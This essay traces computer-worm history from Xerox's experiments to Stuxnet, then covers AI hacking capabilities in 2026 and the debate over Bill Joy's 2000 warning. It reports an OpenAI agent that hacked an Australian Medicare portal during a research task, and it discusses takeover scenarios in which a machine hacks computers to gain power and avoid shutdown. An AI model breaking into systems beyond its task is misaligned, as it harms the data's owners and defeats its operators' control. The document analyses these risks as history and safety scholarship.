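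The first programs that engineers called worms spread only to computers that accepted them. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network and were idle for much of the night. A worm consisted of copies of a program on several of these machines. The copies stayed in contact, and when one stopped responding, the others found an idle computer and started a replacement. A worm had to request the use of each computer, because the computers' design gave it no way to take a machine from a running program. Because a user might have left a disk in an idle computer, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act", the worms did not include the software needed to use one. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another ran an alarm clock that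 telephoned people.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between computers, so that it crashed every machine it entered and then went on to search for another. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, but the two had built in an emergency stop, a message that halted every worm. It worked, though 100 crashed machines remained around the building. They later wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shut down a worm that grew past a set limit.

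The programmers lost control of a worm they had written, on a network where everybody cooperated. They regained control because they had built the worm to obey a stop message and nobody had tried to make it ignore one.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet. His father was chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, Morris wanted to show how poor network security was. His program entered computers by exploiting errors in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let users of one machine access another without a password. He meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

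Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris made the program check for an existing copy before installing itself. But an administrator could then have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it already had a copy, so Morris had the program install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would try the same machine. A computer that already had a copy would gain about ten more after seventy further visits. He had also expected routine shutdowns every week or two to remove the extra copies. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher quoted in Computerwoche, said that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

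In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, reconstructed the night from e-mails and postings. According to his chronology, the worm was running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. and at Stanford by 9 p.m. At 2:38 the next morning, Peter Yee of Berkeley wrote to a mailing list, "We are under attack." Morris had telephoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that they took more than a day to get through. At 7:30 Spafford found his machines too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included a message explaining the problem. He assumed it was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. Forty-eight minutes later he was forwarding the warning to other administrators, and one copy took nearly thirteen hours to reach the University of Maryland. At 10:36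 he sent RISKS the first description of how the worm worked.

Programmers at Berkeley published an interim repair within twelve hours of the first sightings of the worm. Many sites could not receive it, either because the worm had slowed the network that people needed to organise against it or because the sites had disconnected themselves for safety.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm entered. The press reported 6,000, about a tenth of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines, which somebody had applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Most sites were clean after two days, and the worm had destroyed no files,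 though experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it erase them. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not sent customers repairs for the flaws. The court gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Other engineers found the incident more alarming because Morris's aims were mild. After he released the program, the size of the disruption depended on a number he had guessed.

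### How fast a worm could spread

The Code Red worm of July 2001 also contained a mistake, but this one slowed its spread. Every copy of the first version tried the same sequence of addresses, so the copies mostly tried addresses that others had already tried. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and found most of its targets within the day.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, explained its growth with a short equation. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has already entered, and *K* the number of others that one infected computer can find and enter per hour at the start. Then

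da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The worm's growth rate is proportional to the share of vulnerable machines already infected (*a*) multiplied by the share not yet infected (1 − *a*). Growth is exponential at first and levels off as targets run out, as in an epidemic. The total number of vulnerable machines does not appear in the equation, so for a given *K*, the worm infects a large population about as quickly as a small one.

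Records of the attack fitted a *K* of about 1.8. At that rate the worm doubles every 23 minutes at first and goes from a tenth of the vulnerable machines to nine tenths in under two and a half hours. Code Red turned itself off that night and started again on 1 August, when *K* had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the drop that administrators had repaired somewhat more than half of the vulnerable systems in the eleven days between.

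The paper also argued that much faster worms were possible. A worm spends most of its time reaching its first few thousand machines, so an attacker who prepared for that stage could shorten the spread to between a few minutes and an hour. With more preparation it might take tens of seconds, "so fast that no human-mediated counter-response is possible". A slower worm disguised as ordinary traffic might take over ten million computers before anyone noticed. Whoever controlled even one million could shut down large parts of the network, search those machines for secrets, or send false information from them. The paper said this could matter in a war, and it called for a public body to track worms as the Centers for Disease Control track epidemics.

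In January 2003, the Slammer worm confirmed the warning about speed. David Moore and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote the 2002 paper, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It contained no code to damage anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service.

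In *People, Process, and Technology*, Schneier agreed with another specialist who wanted more automation in defence, because people and procedures "work on human timescales, not computer timescales". The security specialist Dan Geer later warned in an essay for the Hoover Institution that instant recovery requires "no people in the loop, meaning runaway trains". The flash crash and Knight Capital's failure were earlier examples of automation going wrong in this way.

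### Stuxnet

None of these worms damaged machinery. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test that commands sent over a network could wreck a diesel generator. Stuxnet was the first known case of an attacker using software to damage machinery.

VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. Over the following months, analysts at the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, worked out its purpose. On most computers it only copied itself. When it found industrial equipment in a particular arrangement, it changed the speed of the motors while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. The arrangement matched the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet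 might have destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges. In 2012 David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the United States and Israel had built it.

The Natanz enrichment plant had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet travelled on portable drives and had to act without further orders. It was designed to mislead the plant's operators, unlike the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, whose screen had misled operators unintentionally.

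Stuxnet showed that a break-in could cause physical damage, the last step in the security engineers' account, but it gave little support to the idea that such damage would be easy or quick. Building it required detailed knowledge of one factory and probably several years. Slammer had spread in minutes, but it had no particular target. No attack before 2014 combined Slammer's speed with Stuxnet's physical effects. The nearest case came in 2017, when the NotPetya worm spread from Ukraine and halted the shipping company Maersk's port terminals.

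### Worms, bots and AI before 2014

Engineers took much of their vocabulary from novels about powerful and sometimes intelligent programs, but they used it for programs that copied themselves without being intelligent. The word "worm" came from John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program while the network exists. Shoch and Hupp considered such a program well beyond the technology of their day. They also recommended Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a program spreads through the world's computers and becomes intelligent. Spafford traced the first published use of "virus" for a self-copying program to David Gerrold's stories about a thinking computer.

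The best-known work on worms has little to do with AI, though no one has counted how often security specialists discussed AI in these years. GAO wrote about passwords, software fixes and who should be in charge. Staniford and colleagues imagined attackers who wanted money, secrets or victory in a war. Even the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, which Schneier called the security mindset in 2008, led most specialists to imagine a human opponent.

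Security engineers were interested in AI as a means of defence. In 1985 Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann, the moderator of RISKS, designed an expert system that would learn each user's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it changed. Spafford's 1994 article *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* came closer to the idea of a program with a life of its own. It compared viruses with the properties researchers used to define living things, but it was concerned with reproduction, which does not require a virus to have aims.

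The worm research also reached people who did think about superintelligence. Leitl (2002), in *Mind-blowing*, forwarded the 2002 paper's abstract to the extropians list with the comment "Sounds useful." On Slashdot's *How to Own the Internet In Your Spare Time* (2002), the reader who submitted the paper called it chilling, and an early commenter wrote that the internet depends on trust.

Stuart Staniford, the paper's first author, later wrote about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms society. In *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (Resilience, 2010), he ranked it as the largest of four problems his children would inherit and presented it as a problem for society as a whole. The post shows that at least one leading worm researcher took advanced AI very seriously, but it isn't evidence that his colleagues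 did.

Daniel Suarez's first novel, *Daemon*, connected automated programs with the loss of human control most directly. Suarez was a database consultant who self-published the book under a pseudonym, according to Rhizome's *Daemon* (2008), an announcement of a talk he gave in San Francisco that August. In the novel, a dying game designer leaves behind a program that monitors the news for his obituary. When the obituary appears, the program begins killing people, recruiting helpers and taking control of companies. It checks for events the designer foresaw and carries out the instructions he attached to them, without understanding any of it. The attacker is still a person, but he is dead, so nobody can arrest him or persuade him to stop.

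The novelist Daniel Suarez gave a talk about the dangers of real-world software. According to the forecaster Paul Saffo's summary, *Daemon* (Saffo 2008), the danger comes from "bots", simple autonomous programs that already decide whether a person gets a mortgage, and not from strong AI, meaning machines with general intelligence like a person's. The programmer and journalist Jonathan Stray attended the talk and wrote about it the next day in *Weak AI Will Win*. As he understood the argument, people could lose control well before anything on the internet became conscious, because they were already handing over their decisions.

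Suarez combined two ways for a program to gain power. Worms take control of computers against their owners' wishes, while a credit-scoring program has power because lenders choose to follow it. Lenders could in principle stop, though one who stopped alone might lose business to the others. Security professionals found the novel's technology believable. The Long Now Foundation (2009), which had hosted the talk, advertised a later reading with praise from William O'Brien, a White House cybersecurity official, who thought the story credible and arguably more frightening than the usual internet doomsday scenario. His blurb shows that the idea had reached people responsible for policy, though it is not a technical review.

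In Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, a security program that government researchers left running by mistake slowly grows into an intelligent opponent and seizes much of the world's computing power. The story is very close to the standard argument for AI risk, which Vinge helped to create.

### Comparison with the standard argument

In the standard argument, a capable machine would break into computers as a step towards some other goal, to gain computing power or to keep copies of itself where nobody could switch them all off. Bostrom's 2014 book lists hacking, strategy and social manipulation among six skills that could make a superintelligence powerful. Programmers saw the connection too, and a Hacker News commenter remarked in 2010 that an AI could buy or hack the computers it needed.

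Sceptics of AI risk often asked how software without hands could gain power over anything. Worms made it easier to believe that it could. By 2010, security engineers could point to one worm that had spread across the internet in minutes and another that had broken centrifuges, though neither had any intelligence. The argument for AI risk also depended on a machine choosing such actions for itself, and worms gave no evidence about that.

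Worms also gave some reason for optimism. People got rid of the Morris worm in days because it had only a few ways into a computer, and it could not spread once administrators had closed them. A machine that could discover new flaws would be able to keep spreading. The history of worms is therefore reassuring only to the extent that software cannot find its own ways in. Before 2014 software could do this only in a very limited sense, because a person had to find the flaws first and write the program around them.

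Better-maintained software would make break-ins harder for a criminal, a government or a machine with goals of its own. Security engineers could therefore recommend repairs without first settling whether such a machine was possible.

### AI hacking in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave a few major technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this arrangement as a way to reduce the risks of wider release.

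Security professionals initially reacted more calmly than governments did. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some professionals considered the alarm overblown. Early users told Axios that such models still needed people to direct them and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

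The research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Glasswing had produced a surge of newly reported flaws, but companies had also spent far more on looking for them, so the model accounted for only part of the surge.

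Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model had improved most at simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence, which used to need a skilled person throughout. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved even faster than that, and a newer version of Mythos completed every simulation the institute had. The remarks about needing human help therefore apply to the models available that spring and are a poor guide to later ones.

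Restricting a model gives defenders time to repair software, as administrators did in the eleven days between Code Red's two outbreaks. That time may be short. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from people who would misuse them.

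That is still the security engineers' old problem of human attackers with better tools. In June 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026), and it reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

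No criminal or foreign government was behind the attack. The break-in appears to have been a means to an ordinary end, which makes it a small, real example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. An agent can break into a system for data without trying to preserve itself or gather power, and the press reports describe access to files, not a program copying itself across a network. Better security on the portal might have prevented the break-in, as any practitioner of the 1980s would have said. But their account did not cover a program that was given a harmless job by its owners and broke into someone else's computer on its own.

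*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism and said the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Officials in Canberra were slow too, judging by the e-mails and texts described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The public did not hear about the breach until September 2026, even though the network was working normally, whereas in 1988 a warning took a day to arrive because the worm had clogged the network.

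## Dangerous knowledge in many hands: Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the replies

In 2000 the programmer Bill Joy warned that organisms and machines able to copy themselves would soon spread through the physical world as worms spread through computers, and that a small group or even one person could build them. Hundreds of readers, many of them programmers, replied over the next few months. Some thought the machines were impossible, some looked forward to them, and some feared Joy's proposed remedy more than the danger.

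### Joy's argument

Joy had led the development of Berkeley Unix, an influential version of the Unix operating system, and had written vi, a text editor that system administrators still used every day. At Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, he had helped design processors and the software behind the Java programming language. *Wired* magazine published his essay in its April 2000 issue, which went on sale on 13 March. Markoff (2000) reported that day that Joy was departing from his industry's usual optimism about itself.

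Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage in it supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions, and people come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. In the second, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Joy then found that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes insane, but he saw some merit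 in the passage's reasoning.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described another way for robots to displace people. In a completely free market, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could pay. Joy had once thought computers would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. After hearing of progress in molecular electronics, he expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough power for an intelligent robot, and that it was then only "a small step" to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself.

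Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control, but the worst result there was a disabled machine or network. A plague or a runaway machine could copy itself in the same way in the physical world.

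Joy also argued that many more people would be able to start such a disaster. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He expected the new technologies to require none of these, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His example for genetics came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist who has lost his family releases a disease in revenge. For nanotechnology he described "gray goo", tiny replicators that consume the living world, and he thought a laboratory accident could release them. He also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, though this was Leslie's own judgement and nobody had a way to measure the risk.

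Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the software and hardware he worked with were so fragile. Others, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, thought bad software would prevent the future Joy described. But Joy expected the extra computing power to arrive anyway, and decades of trying to make software reliable had instead taught him that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He was still working to make software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. He wrote that he would have to stop if he ever came to believe the opposite, and that he could imagine such a day. He did not explain how reliable software could make the world more dangerous, but one possibility is that unreliability was among the things holding back the dangerous machines.

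Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. The first was to leave Earth, but he thought people would probably take their problems with them. The second was to build defences. He discussed Reagan's missile shield and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke's opinion that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself.

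That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, and to the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale, an ethical code for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers willing to enforce it. He admitted that companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy.

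The precedents are weaker than Joy made them sound. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Governments had also given up weapons they saw little use for, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products they expected to sell.

### What Slashdot readers argued about

Slashdot posted a story about Joy's views, then a second on 21 March that linked to his full essay. The second story drew 408 comments. The archived page, Slashdot's *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, keeps 100 of them, or 99 without a duplicate. Of these, 31 made no claim about Joy's subject and are left out of the table below. They included complaints about vi, arguments about religion, links and a coffee recipe. The table counts each of the other 68 once, under the claim that takes up most of it.

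| Main claim | Comments |
|---|---|
| Machines can match human thought, mainly given faster hardware | 12 |
| AI is too weak or too poorly understood | 8 |
| People will put computers in their own bodies, for better or worse | 7 |
| The danger is real and calls for caution | 6 |
| Machines will produce better machines | 5 |
| Machines or altered humans would be welcome heirs or rulers | 4 |
| A bug or an accident would be enough | 3 |
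| Machines would have no reason to compete with people | 3 |
| Genetic engineering is the more pressing issue | 3 |
| Weak opponents in computer games prove little about AI | 3 |
| Joy or his essay is annoying | 3 |
| Machines will take over people's work | 2 |
| Built-in safeguards will protect people | 2 |
| Earlier predictions of doom were wrong | 2 |
| The remedy threatens freedom | 2 |
| Other claims | 3 |

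Someone else sorting the comments would place several in different rows, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The table also counts comments, not people. One commenter, signing as LK, wrote eight of the 99, six of them in the top row as part of a long argument about whether fast hardware matters more than good software. Most of the rest are unsigned, and the page may not be a fair sample of the 408.

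Only one comment was mainly about the power of individuals, the centre of Joy's argument. Its writer agreed that technology would eventually let a single person destroy humanity, but thought developing it was worthwhile even if it ended in extinction. Most of the other comments were arguments about intelligent machines.

One reader raised a concern close to the older worry about faulty software, writing that computers already do things their owners never intended, so "a bug in a sufficiently dangerous technology is all that's required". Another imagined mindless nanomachines that turned the oxygen in the air into some other gas. The Therac-25 had harmed only the patients it treated, but a faulty replicator could make more of itself, so the harm could spread without anyone connecting it to anything else.

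The user xant gave the most careful reason to expect peace. People fight over territory because their ancestors needed land to hunt on, xant argued, and machines would have no such history. They would need electricity, and perhaps somewhere quiet to spread out their solar panels, so conflict would be "like orange trees competing with polar bears". Another commenter thought that a machine with no fear of death would have no reason to reproduce. The argument from instrumental convergence answers both, since it does not depend on a fear of death or a love of territory. The need for energy, which xant conceded, could bring machines into conflict with people, since land covered with solar panels cannot grow food. But xant was right that intelligence does not automatically bring rivalry for its own sake.

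A user called rde suggested growing an electronic brain without fully understanding it, then using it to make a smarter one that the first brain might not understand either. Another comment predicted that within 10 to 60 years robots would be able to design smarter successors, and that new generations would appear almost as fast as anyone could build them. Both comments described I. J. Good's intelligence explosion without naming him.

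One sceptic thought AI was weak because the computer opponents in strategy games such as *Red Alert* and *Age of Empires* played badly, and argued that nobody should want computers flying aircraft. Ed Avis replied that an opponent had to play badly or nobody would enjoy the game. The user ucblockhead added that game companies spent their processing power on graphics. They were right that these opponents were a poor test of AI. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at *StarCraft II*, a game of the same kind. Another sceptic expected suitable hardware within a lifetime but thought that getting it to think would take centuries, a forecast that now looks badly wrong.

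A commenter named Ben wrote that people who lost jobs to machines had always been able to train for other jobs, but that once AI could do those jobs too, and more cheaply, no one would have a reason to hire a person. He asked what would happen when AI cost less than keeping a person alive. This was Moravec's argument in terms of wages. Another commenter liked the idea of never having to work, because it would leave time for music and the stars.

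Programmers drew most clearly on their own experience when they argued about implants. The user dsplat asked whether readers would accept an implant that its maker could monitor or switch off, that they could not legally take apart or criticise, and whose maker accepted no liability if it disabled them. Programmers already made these complaints about software licences. "I want to be able to do my own security patches," dsplat wrote. One reply recommended using only open-source implants, and another objected that companies and armies would develop the technology, so open-source versions might not be available.

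An anonymous commenter was certain that robot makers would build in safeguards such as Asimov's laws, because people were too arrogant to let their creations replace them. The makers of the Therac-25 had also been confident, and they had removed the hardware that would have protected patients.

The user gilroy did not want safeguards of that kind and feared that people would delay intelligent machines out of loyalty to their own species. Intelligence was what made people special, gilroy argued, so intelligent machines would be the heirs of Plato and Jefferson, and parents want their children to go further than they did. This argument answers Joy only if the machines inherit something worth passing on, and a machine built to count grains of sand would not, however intelligent it was.

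### Fear of the remedy

Two days after the magazine went on sale, Peter Trei of RSA Security recommended the essay to the cypherpunks list and to another list for cryptographers. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) assured readers that Joy was no crank and had "reputation capital to burn", which was part of what worried him. Trei called the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter control over others, and expected them to cite it when they tried to restrict privacy and anonymity.

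His audience had good reason to think so. For years the American government had treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, relaxing the rules only in January 2000. Cryptographers had recently seen officials call a branch of mathematics too dangerous to share. Joy had also said openly that the inspections he proposed would require people to give up some privacy.

The Slashdot user joneshenry objected to both Joy's premise and his remedy. The user argued that governments carried out the mass killings of the twentieth century, from the world wars to Cambodia and Rwanda, because killing on that scale takes organisation and resources. Kaczynski was brilliant and murderous, yet he never got beyond homemade bombs. Taking technology away from individuals would therefore leave it with the governments that had done most of the killing. joneshenry also wondered about Joy's motives,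 since a world of central servers and simple terminals would suit a company like Sun.

The historical point is sound, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Joy had predicted that technology would let individuals or small groups cause destruction that once required large organisations. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, partly support both sides. The FBI concluded that one man had sent them, but he was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had access to the bacteria through his job.

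joneshenry was wrong about one detail. Joy had not proposed to use intellectual property law to stop misuse. He had suggested new protection for companies' secrets so that they would accept inspection. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* made the same mistake, but praised the idea.

Relinquishment could also lead to deaths. When Joy spoke in San Francisco early in 2001, he suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. According to a press report reposted as *Re: Bill Joy again*, he said people had walked out on him for suggesting that he could imagine letting one person suffer to protect the group.

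By 2003 Joy had an answer to criticism like Trei's. In the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) asked whether he was calling for something like the war on terrorism, parts of which Joy had criticised. Joy replied that scientists should police themselves and that he did not want the government to do it. He worried about a police state that took away civil liberties in the name of protecting people from terrorists, and doubted that enough people were paying attention to stop it. He also thought people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. But self-policing was a weaker remedy than the inspections he had proposed in 2000. A profession can restrain its own members, but it has little hold over a lone biologist bent on revenge.

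### Replies from engineers and the technology press

Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for scientific supercomputing, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but was glad Joy had started the discussion. He asked why Joy had left out computing, the field both men knew best. Vets already put identity chips in pets, and researchers tracked wild animals by satellite. Karin asked whether parents should do the same to small children, and what would follow if somebody could locate everyone all the time. He thought engineers had a duty to help answer such questions, and that they would deserve what they got if they left the future to politicians, pundits and professional ethicists.

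Some of these dangers arrived sooner than the ones Joy described. Nobody has yet built gray goo, but within ten years of his warning millions of people carried phones that reported their location.

The Register called the essay a landmark and "scary stuff", but doubted that a world of robots was possible in its readers' lifetimes, if at all. It pointed to the relative failure of AI so far, and speculated that somebody might prove that a machine can never be more intelligent than its inventor. AI systems produced research mathematics in 2026 that makes such a limit very hard to believe in. The Register also considered the inspections Joy proposed impractical. It compared his fears to computer viruses, which it considered a minor threat to most users and good business for the companies that sold protection.

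Kevin Kilty (2000) went through the essay premise by premise in *Bill Joy's Fears*. He argued that it was too late to worry about dependence on technology, because the world could not feed its population without it. He doubted that an elite would find ordinary people useless when the most technological economy on Earth could not find enough workers. He also thought Joy had given no argument for an intelligent robot by 2030, or for the claim that a robot species would be a short step from there.

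That last criticism was fair. Joy had estimated computing power and then assumed that intelligence would follow. The argument about workers was weaker, because it described the labour market of 2000, while Joy was writing about machines that could do every job. Kilty ended by predicting that in 2030 a copy of Windows would crash somewhere and a robot would record that its program had performed an illegal operation.

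Other readers doubted that anyone could build a runaway replicator. The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel had written a thesis on self-replicating machines and had once been depressed for months by the thought of gray goo. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000) reported that the people who then tried to design it found it harder than they had expected. Nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one. Toth-Fejel added that a designer could make the stored instructions resist mutation, so that copies would not evolve. This would prevent some accidents, but someone who wanted to cause harm could leave the precaution out.

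Meade (2000) asked other MetaFilter members for their opinion of Joy's essay in the post *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. One member, plinth, replied that Joy had confused having an idea with being able to carry it out. plinth argued that an amateur could make a battery or a resistor at home but not a transistor, and that nanotechnology would be harder still, probably harder than nuclear weapons. Another member, y6y6y6, answered that nobody needs to make transistors because everybody can buy them, and that in thirty years there might be nasty components on sale for "script kiddies", young hackers who use tools that others have written. plinth accepted the logic but doubted that anyone would sell such parts, and was more worried about genetic engineering.

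This exchange of a few short messages showed that Joy's argument depends on somebody else selling the difficult parts, since knowledge alone is rarely enough to make a small group dangerous. Amateurs had already come to release computer viruses this way.

### The Stanford panel

On 1 April 2000 Joy defended his essay at Stanford University. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised the event around the question of whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The speakers included Kurzweil and Moravec, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the writer Kevin Kelly and the astronomer Frank Drake. Several of them worked on AI or closely related subjects, so the panel included Joy's best-informed opponents but is weak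 evidence of what ordinary practitioners thought.

They disagreed about when machine intelligence would arrive. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it soon because computers were improving so fast, while Holland thought nobody understood intelligence well enough for faster computers to help. They also disagreed about relinquishment, but along different lines. Koza gave Joy some support, although he doubted that AI would progress rapidly, while Moravec and Kurzweil sided with Merkle against Joy.

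Merkle offered a technical alternative called the broadcast architecture. Tiny replicating machines would receive their instructions from a central transmitter instead of carrying them, and would stop if the signal stopped. The programmers at Xerox had regained control of their worm in a similar way, by sending it a stop message. Merkle's design would help against accidents, but not against someone who took over the transmitter or built machines that did not need one.

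Merkle made a different objection that week, telling a journalist that relinquishment was foolish because other countries would develop the technology anyway (Chaudhry 2000, *Valley to Bill Joy*). Moravec thought it inevitable and desirable that people would turn into robots. Joy called this attitude fatalism. Merkle's objection is harder to answer, because a country that gives up a technology alone may end up less safe. Joy's proposal needed nearly every country to take part, and his essay did not explain how to achieve that.

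### Whether the industry responded

Joy told Chaudhry that there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry" and that ordinary people seemed better able to see the point. Three years later he told Reiss that few of the criticisms had been well considered.

If Joy meant that technical people had ignored him, he was wrong. By the time he spoke to Chaudhry, in the first week of April, the essay had reached Slashdot, MetaFilter, *The Register* and two lists for cryptographers. Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, had recommended it to nettime, a list for critics of internet culture, because Joy had written it, not because the ideas were new. In July *Wired* printed about ten pages of letters from 85 readers. According to *Responses to Joy in Wired*, a list member who had expected the letters to attack Joy was disappointed that most were favourable.

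Wired's editors, who had published Joy's essay, chose which letters to print in *Rants & Raves* (2000). The letters came from all kinds of people. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, wrote that Joy's record of predictions was a reason to think harder about the subject. Greg Weller, a web developer at a library, sided with "the techno-utopia, live-forever-in-a-silicon-body faction". A social worker hoped the alarm would lead to a serious rethink.

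Joy was closer to the truth if he meant concern. In the Slashdot sample, nine of the 68 comments that made a claim were mainly calls for caution or warnings about accidents. Even people who took him seriously, such as Trei and Karin, proposed no limits on research. One Slashdot user, everstar, accepted the danger and asked what a person with no famous scientific friends should do about it. Joy's essay gave advice to scientists and governments but almost none to system administrators.

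### Comparison with the standard argument

Joy accepted the first step of the standard argument, that machines would surpass people, and his robots that make evolved copies of themselves are a rough version of the second. He had no equivalent of the other two. The harm from his plague and his gray goo doesn't depend on their having goals, and a person might release a plague for any motive. Even in the scenarios about intelligent machines, Moravec's robots push people aside because companies compete, and Kaczynski's machines gain power because people find them useful.

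This difference affects what would prevent a disaster. If the danger is a malicious person with access, keeping the technology away from such people removes most of the danger. In the standard argument, a careful company with good intentions can cause the disaster by giving a very capable machine slightly wrong goals, so controlling access isn't enough. A machine that reliably did what its owner wanted would solve the problem of wrong goals but make Joy's problem worse, because the owner might want to start a plague.

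### Novices, laboratories and the pace of AI in 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) directly tested Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI language models or only the internet. The tasks resembled steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with the models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, and the difference was not significant.

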